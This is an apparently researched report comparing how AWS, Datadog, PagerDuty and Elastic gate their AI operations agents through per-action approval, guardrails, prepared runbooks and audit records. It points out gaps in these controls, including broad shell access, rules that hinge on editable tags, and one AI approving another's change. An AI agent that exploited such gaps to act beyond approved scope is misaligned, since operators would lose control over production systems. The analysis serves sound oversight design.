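When DevOps Agent completes a mitigation plan, an automatic event sends the plan to a temporary build machine. A script turns the plan into a prompt for Kiro, which edits either the application's code or its CloudFormation template, a file that describes the AWS resources the application uses. The pipeline saves the edits on a separate branch and opens a pull request that includes DevOps Agent's reasoning. A developer reviews and merges the request, which is the only human step between the alarm and the repair, and the deployment system applies the change.

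Nobody is present to approve what Kiro does on the build machine, so the command that starts it includes advance approval for its tools. These tools let Kiro read, write and search files and run shell commands. AWS says this selection follows least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs. But shell commands can start almost any program, so what Kiro can do depends largely on the credentials and network access the customer gives the build machine.

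AWS limits Kiro's edits in two ways. First, it uses a "steering file" to instruct Kiro to change no more than three files, create or delete none, add no new dependencies (outside software that the application relies on), and make no changes if the plan is ambiguous. Kiro uses a language model, which may not follow these instructions. Second, the build process checks the number of changed files, looks for edits to protected files such as the pipeline's own configuration, and checks the formatting of the code and settings files. AWS lists no automatic check for new dependencies, so the reviewer has to notice them.

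These checks run after Kiro finishes. They can keep an edit out of the pull request, but they cannot undo a shell command that has already changed something outside the repository. A correctly formatted file can also contain the wrong fix.

| | Directed action | Kiro pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the repair | An operator's request | A completed mitigation plan |
| What a person approves | A proposed operation | A set of file edits |
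| What applies the change | DevOps Agent | The deployment system |
| Whose permissions apply | The action role, narrowed by a session policy | The deployment system's |

A single merge can affect more of the live system than one directed action. Three edited files may describe dozens of resources, and the deployment system changes those resources with its own permissions. DevOps Agent's refusals do not apply at that stage. If Kiro removes a resource from the template and the reviewer misses the removal, the deployment system may delete that resource even if DevOps Agent would have refused to.

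The pipeline could also make some repairs that directed actions do not support. If a faulty template had left out the database's firewall rule, Kiro could add it there. Takayama, however, had caused the failure by deleting the rule from the live system, so if the template still contained it, Kiro would have had nothing to correct. A route that DevOps Agent adds directly may be missing from the template, which creates the kind of drift described earlier.

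AWS writes that the whole cycle takes minutes but gives no timings from a company that uses the pipeline. The time depends largely on how soon a developer reviews the request.

### Does Ops Agent keep the rule?

According to MarketBeat's machine-written report of the keynote (2026), AWS presented Ops Agent at its re:Invent conference in early December 2026 as the next evolution of DevOps Agent and made it generally available. The agent can review changes before they reach production and help investigate and resolve problems. MarketBeat does not mention approval, and as with DevOps Agent, the word "resolve" leaves unclear what the product may do by itself.

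No AWS page about Ops Agent was found. It is therefore not established whether an operator must still approve every write action.

AWS's available documents support the per-operation approval rule only for DevOps Agent. The change log records no relaxation of the rule between the launch of directed actions and October 29, 2026. AWS's monthly summary of new features in late November still used the name DevOps Agent, and its introduction mentions faster investigations and a way to connect many accounts at once, but no change to approvals. If Ops Agent is an expanded version of the same product, the rule probably applies to it too.

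There is also some reason to expect the approval rule to change. Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president who presented Ops Agent, discussed AI agents in general in a Mint interview published on December 2, *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in*. He said that people who must approve every step may eventually approve without checking, and that they should set broader limits and leave repetitive work to agents. That week AWS also previewed Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to keep agents within set limits. Sivasubramanian did not say that AWS had dropped approvals from Ops Agent, but his criticism applies to how DevOps Agent handles them. Customers who move to Ops Agent should confirm the approval rule before giving the agent an action role.

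## Standing rules on actions and resources in Datadog Bits

Customers use rules called guardrails to decide in advance which changes by Bits, Datadog's AI agent, need a person's approval. Each guardrail names an action and the resources it may affect. For example, one might let Bits raise a memory limit in a test system without approval, while another requires an engineer to approve the same change in production. Bits cannot make a change that no guardrail covers.

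Bits Investigation looks for the cause of a failure, and Bits Remediation suggests fixes. An alert normally starts an investigation, though engineers can also start one manually, according to LeMagIT's *Observabilité, SIEM, développement… Datadog décline ses agents IA Bits* (2026), a French trade report on Datadog's June conference. LeMagIT reports that even complex analyses take two to four minutes. Bits Remediation then lists next steps, which can include messages to colleagues, code fixes and changes to the running infrastructure.

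### Three ways to change infrastructure

Datadog's *Bits Remediation*, as of November 27, 2026, describes three modes for infrastructure actions, such as rolling back a release or rebooting a server.

| Mode | Who makes the change | When a person decides | Guardrail | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual recommendation | The engineer, with a command copied from Bits | Before each change | None mentioned | Available |
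| One-click action | Bits | Before each change | Required | Available for Kubernetes, preview for AWS |
| Autonomous remediation | Bits | When writing the guardrail | Required, set to Allow | Preview |

An engineer who copies a command runs it with their own credentials and can edit it first, for example to try a smaller memory increase. A one-click action uses the access the customer has given Bits, so the approver may be able to start a change they could not make themselves.

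Datadog presents this as a benefit. In *Remediate issues autonomously with Bits Infrastructure Operations*, its product managers Hsiao, Kalish and Vaidyanathan write that application engineers can safely fix infrastructure problems while platform engineers, who run the shared systems, control the guardrails. But they add that infrastructure teams do this work today because application teams sometimes lack the expertise to respond confidently. An application engineer who approves a fix may therefore lack the expertise to judge it.

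In June, Datadog said that guardrails kept responders "in control of what gets executed". This is true of one-click actions, but under an Allow rule, the person who wrote the rule has that control, and the engineer on call may learn of a change only after it is made.

Bits Remediation was still in private preview at that point, and LeMagIT reported that it handled a small number of Kubernetes errors. Datadog vice-president Yrieix Garnier told LeMagIT that the company started with infrastructure because it knew that subject best. A copy of Datadog's *Bits Remediation* from November 21 still labels one-click actions a preview and lists no autonomous mode.

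### What a guardrail specifies

According to Hsiao and colleagues, guardrails can restrict remediation by resource, environment, type of action and other tags. Tags are labels that customers attach to their resources, such as "env:prod" for production. In the post's example, a team lets Bits adjust memory limits for the checkout-api service in staging, a test environment, but requires approval for the same change in production. The table also includes a restart that the team has no rule for.

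| Action | Resource | Environment | Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the memory limit | checkout-api | Staging | Allow | Bits makes the change |
| Adjust the memory limit | checkout-api | Production | Approval required | Bits waits |
| Restart | checkout-api | Production | None | Bits cannot make the change |

An engineer who wants the restart has to carry it out by hand or have someone add a guardrail.

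The rule can be written in the same form as the one for AWS's agent. Let *o* be one action on one resource. P(*o*) means that Bits has technical permission to take the action, L(*o*) that an Allow guardrail covers it, Q(*o*) that a guardrail requiring approval covers it, and A(*o*) that an authorised person has approved it. The symbol ∨ means "or".

runs(*o*) ⇒ P(*o*) ∧ [L(*o*) ∨ (Q(*o*) ∧ A(*o*))]

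AWS's DevOps Agent needs A(*o*) for every operation *o*, whereas Bits can perform *o* without it if L(*o*) holds. If neither L(*o*) nor Q(*o*) holds, Bits cannot perform *o*, even if an engineer wants it to.

The formula does not specify which rule applies when two guardrails overlap. For example, a team might allow all memory changes in staging but require approval for every change to checkout-api. Neither *Bits Remediation* nor the post by Hsiao and colleagues explains how such conflicts are resolved, so teams should test these combinations on a resource where a mistake would do no harm.

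Both documents describe guardrails that allow an action or require approval, but neither describes one that forbids it. Customers can forbid an action by not writing a rule that covers it, but this is awkward when a rule is broad. For example, a team that wants Bits to restart everything in staging except one shared database may have to write an Allow rule that lists or tags all the other resources.

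Hsiao and colleagues also mention no limit on the size of the memory increase in their example. If guardrails have no such limit, the staging rule would cover an increase from 512 megabytes to 64 gigabytes as well as one to 1 gigabyte. A leaking program could then use up memory that other programs on the same machine need.

Guardrails also depend on accurate tags. If an engineer copies a staging configuration to production and forgets to change the "env:staging" tag, the Allow rule meant for staging could cover a live service. Anyone who can edit tags may therefore be able to change whether Bits needs approval.

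Datadog offers three guardrail templates, called Conservative, Balanced and Permissive. Hsiao and colleagues name them but don't list their rules. Permissive presumably allows the most without approval, but it is unclear from the names whether, for example, Balanced would let Bits restart a production service. Teams should read every rule in a template before they turn on autonomous remediation, since Datadog cannot know which of a customer's services can be restarted safely.

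### Who writes the rules

*Bits Remediation* states that "admins" control which actions Bits can take and who must approve them. It is less clear which Datadog permission this requires. As of August 26, 2026, Datadog's *권한*, the Korean edition of its permissions reference, listed four permissions under Bits AI, for viewing investigations, running and configuring them, using the chat assistant, and using Bits Code, Datadog's coding agent. None mentions guardrails or the approval of infrastructure actions.

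The Standard role includes permission to run and configure investigations without administrator rights. If that permission also covered writing guardrails, a Standard user could waive approval for a whole class of changes, much as an Author can in Azure SRE Agent. Datadog's reference to admins suggests that it does not. Customers can check by trying to create a guardrail from a Standard account.

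### A second layer of permission

Hsiao and colleagues write that Bits can apply an approved fix to a Kubernetes cluster through the Datadog Agent. The Datadog Agent is a conventional program, not an AI agent, that customers install on their machines to collect measurements. It can include a "private action runner", which carries out operations inside the customer's systems.

Datadog's *Execution Policies* describes a separate set of rules for these runners. Each policy allows or denies a set of actions on machines with certain tags, and a Kubernetes policy can apply only to particular namespaces (subdivisions of a cluster). Datadog refuses any action that no policy allows, and a deny policy overrides every allow policy. The default policies permit only reading, so someone has to add a policy before a runner under this system can change anything.

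*Execution Policies* does not mention Bits or its guardrails. If Bits sends its changes through such a runner, a policy could block a patch that an engineer has already approved. A deny policy could also serve as an emergency stop, even for changes the guardrails allow.

However, these execution policies apply only to "ownerless" runners, which customers enrol with a shared key not tied to any user. According to Datadog's *Use Private Actions*, the guided installation creates a runner that belongs to a user and uses connections configured separately for each outside system. A customer who used the guided installation therefore cannot rely on an execution policy to stop Bits.

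Datadog also checks whether a policy applies to the user who requested the action. This check works for a one-click action if the approver counts as the requester. *Execution Policies* does not explain who the requester is when Bits acts on its own.

### One patch in four clusters

A screenshot in *Bits Remediation* shows Bits proposing the same patch for a deployment in four production clusters, with a separate Approve button for each cluster. A cluster is a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together. A deployment describes how an application should run there, including its memory limit, and a patch edits part of that description.

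Suppose the patch raises the checkout service's memory limit. The number of decisions depends on the guardrails.

| Guardrails | Decisions during the incident | Patches without approval | Patches Bits cannot apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for all four clusters | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow for one, approval for three | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Allow for all four | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Approval for three, no rule for one | 3 | 0 | 1 |

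With four separate buttons, the engineer can patch the least busy cluster first and check the result before patching the others, so a bad patch affects only that cluster. But the engineer can also press all four buttons within a few seconds, making at most one judgement for all four approvals.

Under an Allow rule for all four clusters, nobody has to approve the patch during the incident. Someone decided once, when writing the rule, perhaps months earlier and without seeing this patch. If the fault came back six times in a year, the approval rule would require 24 decisions during the incidents and the Allow rule none.

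*Bits Remediation* does not explain whether, under an Allow rule, Bits patches one cluster and checks the result before moving to the next. If Bits patches all four at once, a bad change could reach every production cluster before anyone notices. The team could reduce this risk by allowing the patch in one cluster and requiring approval in the others, if the clusters have different tags.

Bits posts to Slack after each change it makes without approval, but only if the team has specified a channel in the guardrail. Otherwise, engineers may not learn of the change until they check the investigation or Datadog's record of past actions.

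After a patch, an engineer can click "Verify Resolution" to check whether the original problem is gone. The result may first be "Not resolved yet", because errors from before the patch still count. An engineer who patches one cluster as a trial therefore has to wait for the monitor to recover before judging the result. Even a recovered monitor does not rule out a memory leak, because a higher memory limit hides a leak for a while without fixing it.

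### Approval from Slack or Claude Code

Customers can set up Slack notifications that let an engineer approve a one-click action without opening Datadog. This helps at night, when the engineer may only have a phone. Hsiao and colleagues write that the remediation plan appears in Slack as well as in Datadog, so the approver can at least see what Bits would do.

LeMagIT describes an "Agent Trace View" that shows how the agent reached its conclusion and cites the data it used. Datadog does not appear to require approvers to open this view, so they could approve a plan without seeing the evidence behind it, such as the memory graph that distinguishes a leak from a memory limit that is set too low.

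A Slack channel may include people who should not approve production changes. Hsiao and colleagues write that Bits waits for an "authorized user", which suggests that channel membership is not enough to approve a change.

Engineers can also use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review open issues and act on those that need approval. Claude Code connects to Datadog through an interface that Datadog provides for AI tools. Hsiao and colleagues do not explain whether Claude Code could send an approval itself. If it could, one AI system might approve another's change, and an approval would prove that a person made the decision only if Datadog required a person to confirm it.

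### Messages, tickets and code fixes

A remediation plan can contain steps with different approval rules. A sample plan in *Bits Remediation* has steps to declare an incident, update a Kubernetes deployment, create a Jira ticket, fix the code and verify the result. Datadog states the guardrail requirement only for infrastructure actions, which in this plan means the deployment update.

Declaring the incident and creating the ticket are triage actions. Bits can also send Slack messages and page engineers. It fills in the text from its investigation, and the engineer reviews and runs each action, so the engineer can catch a wrong diagnosis before paging a colleague. Azure SRE Agent, by contrast, can send emails without an Approve button even in review mode.

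Once a customer has set up Bits Code, Bits uses it to draft a fix for any failure it traces to the code, unless the customer turns off automatic drafts. An engineer can compare the draft with the existing code and ask Bits to revise it. The engineer then creates a pull request.

An optional setting called auto-push lets Bits open a pull request without a person first deciding whether the draft is worth proposing. A person still has to review and merge it. The setting saves a click during an incident, but it could fill the review queue with weak proposals, because every investigation that traces the incident to code may produce a pull request.

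Auto-push does not affect infrastructure actions. A team can let Bits open pull requests freely while requiring approval for every change to a live cluster, or allow some live changes without approval and keep pull requests manual.

### What Action History records

Datadog describes Action History as an auditable record of every action that Bits has taken, including triage and infrastructure actions. Each entry contains:

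- the action's status, start and end times, duration and connection
- the guardrail that covered it and who initiated it
- the root cause and impact that led to it, with a link to the investigation

These details show an auditor which rule allowed a patch and why Bits proposed it. If the rule is too broad, the auditor can filter the list by action type and look for other changes made under the same rule.

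An auditor can learn little from the documented fields about how carefully anyone checked a proposal. The fields don't include when Bits made the proposal, so an auditor cannot tell whether the approver took five seconds or five minutes. The duration is listed with the execution details, so it probably measures how long the action ran. Datadog also lists no field for what evidence the approver opened, what changes they requested or what reasons they gave.

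The person who "initiated" a one-click action is presumably the approver, though *Bits Remediation* does not define the term. It also does not explain whom the field names after an autonomous action, which could be Bits, the author of the guardrail or the person who started the investigation.

Action History lists actions that Bits has taken, so it probably omits proposals that engineers reject or ignore. If so, nobody could calculate an approval rate from it alone. It would also omit commands that engineers copy and run themselves, so a team that prefers manual recommendations could follow Bits's advice every day and have almost no actions listed.

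### Faults that are not yet incidents

Bits Infrastructure Operations, which Datadog announced in preview in June 2026, looks for common faults and tries to fix them before they become incidents. These faults include full disks, programs that keep crashing, and security certificates about to expire. The product covers Kubernetes, servers, networks and serverless functions, which are small programs that run on demand. According to Datadog's *Bits Infrastructure Operations*, the preview is open to existing customers of certain Datadog monitoring products.

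Bits fixes a fault automatically if a guardrail allows it. Otherwise it investigates, prepares a plan and waits for approval. It ranks the issues that need attention by business impact and can send regular summaries to Slack.

Approvers may have more time to read the evidence here than during an outage, since the checkout page is still working. But there may be many small proposals, and no engineer has been paged to deal with them, so a request can sit in a Slack channel until the disk is full. Guardrails can reduce the queue, and after repeated approvals of the same fix, Bits can suggest a rule that allows it automatically.

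One example in the post by Hsiao and colleagues contradicts the rules it is meant to illustrate. A team allows Bits to patch staging but requires approval in production. Bits finds a staging service with too little memory, but waits for approval "because the production guardrail requires approval". Under the team's rules, Bits should have patched the service immediately. The example should probably have described a production service.

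If the customer keeps its settings in files, a patch to the live system can cause the drift described earlier. Bits can open a pull request that updates the file to match. The repair then needs two decisions, one on the patch and one on the pull request, perhaps from different people. Even if an Allow rule permits the patch, someone must merge the pull request for the fix to last.

Customers seem open to some automation. *DASH 2026* (TechTarget, 2026) cites a survey of 400 people by the research firm Omdia, in which 86% were comfortable with AI making low-risk configuration changes autonomously. The survey measured attitudes, and respondents may disagree about what counts as low risk. TechTarget also wrote in June that nobody outside Datadog yet had data on the quality of the fixes or on how often autonomous remediation finished without human help.

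Another feature of Bits Infrastructure Operations, Proactive Remediation, checks proposed changes before they reach production. When a developer opens a pull request for Kubernetes settings, Bits compares the new settings with the service's processor and memory use, number of running copies and past traffic. It might warn that a new processor limit is below the service's regular peak. Bits comments with the evidence and a suggested fix, and the developer decides whether to apply the fix. The comparison relies on past behaviour, so it may miss a problem that appears only when traffic exceeds anything Datadog has recorded.

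## Limiting agents to prepared runbooks in PagerDuty and Elastic

Under runbook scoping, people write each repair beforehand, and the agent can only choose among those repairs. A Datadog guardrail, by contrast, limits which changes Bits may make but still lets it write the patch. PagerDuty's SRE Agent, which the company renamed Paige in autumn 2026, recommends prepared procedures called incident workflows. According to PagerDuty's October documentation, a responder decides whether to run one. Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring logs, lets customers build workflows that pause for approval before a repair.

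### Text runbooks and executable runbooks

If a server's disk is filling up with logs, engineers might use a text runbook with instructions to compress old log files and delete any older than a week. An agent has to turn those instructions into commands, and it might delete a folder that isn't in the runbook. The text influences the agent, but only the agent's permissions limit the commands it can issue. The troubleshooting guides that customers upload to Azure SRE Agent are text runbooks.

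Chen, Pham and McAlister handle the same fault with an executable runbook in *Automated Reliability*, a guide published by Elastic. When a disk is more than 90% full, an Elastic workflow checks that the server has sent logs within the last 300 seconds, since a repair would probably fail on a disconnected server. The workflow then starts a fixed script in Ansible Tower, a tool that runs administrative scripts on other machines. The script receives only the server's name and the type of repair, then rotates the logs and clears the cache.

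An alert starts this workflow, so no AI is involved. If an AI agent could reach the servers only through the same script, it could still run the cleanup on the wrong server, but it could not delete a folder of its own choosing.

Let *L* be the library of runbooks the agent can start, and *V*(*r*) the parameter values that runbook *r* accepts. For any operation *o* that the agent causes:

runs(*o*) ⇒ *o* is a step of *r* with parameters *v*, for some *r* in *L* and *v* in *V*(*r*)

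An agent limited to three runbooks, each of which accepts one of 50 server names, has 150 possible runs, and a team could check them all in advance. A team could not list every possible command for an agent that composes its own. The restriction also depends on narrow parameters, because a runbook that accepts any command as text and runs it lets the agent compose its own commands again.

A text runbook poses little risk if the agent cannot make changes to the system. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a workflow finds up to three documents about a payment error, and an AI agent summarises the likely fix for a Slack channel. The summary may be wrong, but an engineer still has to make the change.

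### How Paige recommends a workflow

Paige uses both kinds of runbook. It reads text runbooks from documentation systems such as Confluence, and responders can upload more. Customers can also write "skills", text instructions that guide Paige in particular situations. PagerDuty's *Connectors, Tools, and Skills*, as of October 11, 2026, warns that Paige may not use a skill even when an incident matches it. PagerDuty's sample skill tells Paige to search two log systems for a security warning and, if it finds one, to recommend a workflow that alerts the security team. That workflow is an executable procedure that someone set up beforehand.

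PagerDuty's *Paige Recommended Workflows*, also as of October 11, describes how a recommendation becomes an action:

1. Paige reviews the alert data, past incidents, connected services and the conversation so far.
2. A responder clicks "Recommend a Workflow", and Paige evaluates every incident workflow in the account.
3. If Paige finds a match with high confidence, it shows its first choice and any alternatives, with a short reason for each.
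4. The responder clicks "Run recommended workflow" or asks for a different one, such as a rollback.
5. PagerDuty runs the workflow and records the run in the incident's timeline.

A recommended workflow can run only once per incident. This prevents a frustrated responder from restarting a service repeatedly, but it also prevents a second cleanup if a disk fills up again before the incident is over.

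After the run, Paige confirms that the workflow executed, which does not prove that the service recovered. Russo (2026) writes in *SRE Agent Enhancements*, a post on PagerDuty's blog, that the agent also confirms that the fix worked before resolving the incident. No description of how it checks was found. If Paige closed an incident too early, responders might stop looking for the cause.

PagerDuty's example suggests that the company expects responders to review recommendations fairly quickly. *New enhancements to PagerDuty's SRE Agent* (Russo, May 2026) describes the agent finding a 15% increase in checkout errors, linking it to a recent database migration, and recommending a "Database Optimization Workflow". The responder runs the workflow "after a quick gut check". The example is invented, and the workflow is the right one. In a real incident, an engineer might want to check whether optimising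 the database would help if the migration itself was faulty.

### When a responder must act

PagerDuty's marketing makes the agent sound more independent than its documentation does. On September 2, *Resolve incidents faster with SRE Agent* said that the agent "carries out approved automations" and that people step in "only when it truly matters". "Approved" could mean that someone approved the workflow when adding it to the library, or that someone approves each run.

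The October documentation supports the second meaning, because the responder clicks a button before the recommended workflow runs. PagerDuty's *Paige (SRE Agent)*, as of October 16, also lists five capabilities. Four retrieve information, one adds a note to an incident, and none starts a workflow. This list is weaker evidence because it also omits the log searches that PagerDuty describes elsewhere in the document.

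A prepared workflow can still start without that click. According to PagerDuty's *Add SRE Agent as Virtual Responder* (May 18, 2026), customers can add a conditional trigger that starts a workflow automatically when an incident is created or updated on a chosen service. A team could use this trigger to run the disk cleanup without approval during the incident, but Paige would not be choosing the repair.

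An outside AI assistant can also start a workflow through PagerDuty's interface for AI tools. PagerDuty's *Incident response automation* says this works only if the customer enables write tools, and warns users to understand the suggested actions before confirming them. The assistant's own settings probably determine whether it waits for confirmation. On September 4, PagerDuty deprecated the self-hosted version of the interface and told customers to move to a hosted one, where the switch for write tools may work differently.

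| Route | What selects the workflow | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Paige's recommendation | Paige, or the responder who asks for another | The responder's click |
| Conditional trigger | A rule written in advance | PagerDuty's software |
| Outside assistant with write tools | The engineer or the assistant | The assistant |

Paige may also be able to make one kind of change from outside the workflow library, because its GitHub connector includes a tool called "Revert PR". Administrators choose which tools Paige may use, and PagerDuty writes that Paige can use a connector's tools automatically or on request. PagerDuty does not explain what "Revert PR" does. On GitHub, reverting a pull request normally opens a new pull request that undoes the old one, and someone has to merge it. Paige's tool probably still requires someone to merge the new pull request, but a customer who wants to limit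 Paige strictly to prepared workflows should turn the tool off.

### Controls on teams and runbook authors

On June 24, 2026, PagerDuty (2026) gave early-access customers a way to limit its AI features to particular teams. Its *Platform Release Notes* (2026) list the control as generally available on July 30, and later notes list it as generally available again on October 2. The control determines who can use the agent, but PagerDuty does not describe it as limiting which workflows the agent may recommend, so a team with access may see recommendations for both harmless and risky workflows.

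Another PagerDuty feature, Automation Actions, lets responders run prepared jobs during an incident. According to PagerDuty, administrators can create and edit these jobs, and team managers can do so for their own teams. Responders cannot edit them, so during the disk failure, a responder could start the cleanup but not change what it deletes.

A prepared runbook lets a less experienced engineer use an expert's repair. PagerDuty's *Runbook Automation for Faster Incident Response* says an automated runbook can be "executed by anyone, including AI agents". But as with Datadog's one-click actions, whoever starts the repair may be unable to judge whether it suits the incident.

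### What PagerDuty had shipped by December 2026

In spring 2026, PagerDuty planned to offer the agent as a "virtual responder" in early access in the second quarter and to give it full autonomy in the second half of the year. It met the first target by starting early access on April 30, according to its *Trigger SRE Agent from Incident Workflows now available for Early Access* (2026). A workflow could now call in the agent as soon as an incident began, so the agent started investigating before anyone opened the incident.

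On July 31, PagerDuty made this feature generally available and began early access for another, which puts Paige on an escalation policy, the rules for whom PagerDuty pages and in what order. According to PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy*, as of October 11, Paige investigates alongside the on-call engineer and does not replace anyone. Only a Manager or Admin can add Paige to a policy. Both features let Paige investigate autonomously, but neither lets it start a repair.

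PagerDuty made broader claims when it relaunched the agent as Paige in November. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *PagerDuty launches Paige AI agent & PD Labs in ANZ* that Paige can help teams remediate incidents with human approval or "autonomously in lower-risk situations". In December, PagerDuty's chief executive, John DiLullo, said that customers set the level of autonomy, according to MarketBeat's *What PagerDuty (PD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

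The PagerDuty documentation found for this report doesn't describe such a setting or define a lower-risk situation. The latest release notes found end on October 2, a month before the relaunch, so PagerDuty may have added the setting since. The evidence therefore shows that PagerDuty shipped automatic investigation, but not that it shipped full autonomy. Customers should find out where the autonomy setting is and what it defaults to before they let Paige use workflows that change production systems.

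### Runbooks that the agent writes

In August, Russo wrote that the agent generates a new runbook after an incident so that the next repair is faster. In its documentation, PagerDuty calls the result a playbook, and it appears to be text. PagerDuty advises responders to request a playbook at the end of each incident, review it, and copy the approved version to their knowledge base. No feature was found that enforces this advice.

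A new playbook does not appear to become an executable workflow by itself. Someone has to build the workflow before Paige can recommend it for the responder to run.

A playbook that nobody has reviewed may still influence Paige's advice. Paige keeps a memory for each service, including repair steps it generates from past incidents. It adds to this memory when an incident is resolved. Customers can inspect, correct or redact this memory, but PagerDuty documents no approval step before Paige uses it.

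Suppose one engineer clears the logs on the full disk while a colleague stops the faulty program that was writing them. The disk recovers, and Paige records the cleanup as the fix. The next time the program fails, Paige recommends the cleanup, and the disk fills again within the hour. Better records could prevent some of these mistakes. In ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’*, Arnaud Lagarde, a PagerDuty vice-president, said customers should first deploy the company's Scribe agent, which documents incidents, because people write down too little to support automatic repairs. But a fuller record will also contain theories that the responders later abandoned.

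According to APMdigest's *PagerDuty Advance Released*, PagerDuty also has a feature that turns plain-English prompts into runbook automations. If an engineer gives it one of Paige's playbooks, AI will have written both the procedure and the script. An administrator or team manager would have to add the script as an automation action, but we found no requirement that a second person review it, so the manager could be the only person who reads it before responders can run it.

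Elastic's workflows are text files, so teams can manage them like code. Chen and colleagues suggest reviewing them in pull requests and testing them before deployment. Pull request review is a stronger check than PagerDuty's advice because a repository can require a second reviewer, as long as nobody can edit the live workflow directly.

### Elastic's approval step

In Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, an AI agent investigates an online checkout failure, and a prepared workflow controls the repair. The suspected cause is outdated prices stored on one server. The workflow searches the last 30 minutes of logs for matching errors, has the agent analyse the cause, and saves the analysis in a case file. It then pauses at a step called `waitForInput` until a reviewer answers yes or no.

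If the reviewer approves, the workflow runs the repair, which Elastic only simulates here, then searches for errors again and adds the result to the case. If the reviewer declines, the workflow records the decision and runs nothing. Elastic argues that a sound approval links five things.

| Element | What Elastic wants on record | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What supports the proposal | The number of matching errors and the agent's analysis |
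| Action | The exact action, target and expected effect | Clear the price store on checkout-worker-07 |
| Person | Who decided, and when | A yes-or-no form with optional notes |
| Deadline | When the request expires | 30 minutes after the run starts |
| Outcome | What ran and whether it worked | The simulated repair and a new error count |

The agent cannot alter the proposal, because the action and the server are written into the workflow. The workflow therefore requests approval to repair checkout-worker-07 even if the agent's analysis points to a different server or the search finds no errors. The request shows the error count but refers the reviewer to the case for the agent's analysis, so a reviewer in a hurry could approve a repair that the analysis contradicts.

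The sample falls short of Elastic's own standard for two of the elements. The second search runs right after the repair but covers the last five minutes, so it still counts errors from before the repair, as Datadog's "Verify Resolution" does, and cannot yet show whether the service has recovered. To identify the reviewer, Elastic suggests a Slack message that begins "Approved by" but then inserts the reviewer's notes instead of a name. Elastic's execution record may still identify the reviewer, but the sample's case comments do not.

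Reviewers can also respond through an API, so, as with AWS's agent, a recorded approval alone does not prove that a person made the decision.

### What happens when the deadline passes

The waitForInput step has no deadline by default, so a request can wait indefinitely. Someone could approve the repair days later, when the evidence no longer describes the state of the server. Elastic's example avoids this with a 30-minute limit, but the limit applies to the whole run:

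*t*(investigation) + *t*(wait) + *t*(repair) + *t*(check) ≤ 30 minutes

If the investigation takes four minutes, the reviewer has at most 26 minutes to decide. There might be time for the repair but not for the check that follows if the reviewer approves in the last minute.

Elastic wants an expired request to "fail closed", meaning the repair does not run, and warns customers never to treat silence as approval. But it also tells them to check how the timeout behaves in their version of the software and to add their own escalation or cancellation if necessary.

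In the sample workflow, an expired request would probably leave little trace in the case, because the workflow adds a comment after an approval or a refusal but has no step for a missed deadline. The last comment would still show that no action had run yet, nobody would receive an alert, and customers would keep seeing checkout errors. Elastic recommends that teams with more than a few paused runs keep a list of pending decisions with their age, owner and severity.

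Elastic describes four stages in which the agent first gathers evidence, then recommends actions, then acts with approval, and finally acts alone on a narrow class of incidents. It advises teams to measure how often reviewers accept proposals, how long they take, whether the repairs work, and how often someone has to roll them back before moving to the last stage, but gives no thresholds. When the agent acts alone, the workflow should still keep its evidence, permissions and checks.

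### How a prepared runbook can still cause harm

A tested runbook does not help if it addresses a different fault. If a growing database is filling the disk, a log cleanup frees little space and may erase evidence of the cause. Paige reads only the first 2,000 characters of an incident note and of an alert's custom details, so a warning further down, such as one that a team is moving the database, would not affect its recommendation.

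Sometimes no prepared runbook fits an incident. Microsoft's *PagerDuty incidents* uses this point to promote Azure SRE Agent, which reasons about each incident individually, over PagerDuty's predefined workflows. That flexibility helps with new failures, but teams give up the short list of possible repairs that they can test in advance. PagerDuty leaves incidents that no runbook fits to people. In May, Russo wrote that people are often still needed when a problem is new, major or only partly understood.

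A prepared runbook can still run with the wrong parameters. The disk-cleanup workflow takes the server's name from the alert, so if the alert names the wrong server, the script runs correctly on the wrong server. Elastic's checkout workflow avoids this by naming one server in its text, but a team would need a separate version for every server. A compromise is to let the runbook accept only names from a fixed list, such as servers in the test environment.

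Chen and colleagues warn that a script which safely restarts one failed server could take down a whole platform if a configuration error makes every server fail together. Suppose a service runs on ten servers, and each restart takes two minutes. Restarting them one at a time takes 20 minutes and leaves nine untouched at any moment, whereas restarting all ten together takes two minutes but keeps the service offline throughout. If the configuration error remains, the servers fail again and the script restarts them again.

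The disk-cleanup workflow from the same guide does not prevent this. It counts how many of the service's servers have alerts but uses the count only to choose which Slack channel to notify, so if all ten disks fill up, the script runs ten times. Repeating a log cleanup does little harm, but a team that replaced the cleanup with a restart would have the problem the guide warns about. PagerDuty's limit of one run per incident would not help if each server's alert opened its own incident. The workflow would need a condition that stops the repair and calls an engineer when, for example, more than a quarter of the servers have alerts.

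## Enforced rules in place of human approval

In 2026 AWS and Microsoft both argued that people should approve fewer agent actions one by one and instead set limits in advance, which software outside the agent would enforce. On December 1, AWS released a preview of AWS Greenlight, a product built on this idea. Greenlight can stop an agent from breaking a rule, but it can't stop mistakes that the rules allow, such as restarting the wrong service.

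### The case against approving every action

According to Inside IT, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said at the re:Invent conference in December that many companies still have people watch their agents and approve each action separately, and that this limits the technology's usefulness. In Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026), AWS marketing chief Julia White said that workers now have to review, approve and verify actions in processes that companies had meant to automate, and that companies therefore lose part of the expected benefit. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users think constantly waiting for people defeats the purpose of automation.

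None of these reports measures the time approvals take or the mistakes approvers catch. AWS also had a commercial interest in the argument, since it was launching a product to replace some of those approvals.

Marc Brooker, an AWS vice-president and engineer, told Mint that people should be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". A person in the loop decides on each action while the agent works, whereas a person on the loop decides beforehand what the agent may do and which data it may reach, and then supervises. If the checkout service needs a restart tonight, an engineer in the loop has to approve it, while an engineer on the loop decided last month which services the agent may restart and reads about the restart in the morning. A Datadog guardrail set to Allow already works this second way.

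AWS has also described, on its architecture blog, a scoring scheme that gradually removes human approval. Every new agent starts with read-only access, however well it did in tests. With a score above 40 out of 100, it can perform write operations, and a person approves the risky ones. Above 90, it gets full access, and people only audit its actions afterwards. The scheme relaxes approval because the agent has performed well so far, whereas Greenlight's rules are supposed to hold even when the agent performs badly.

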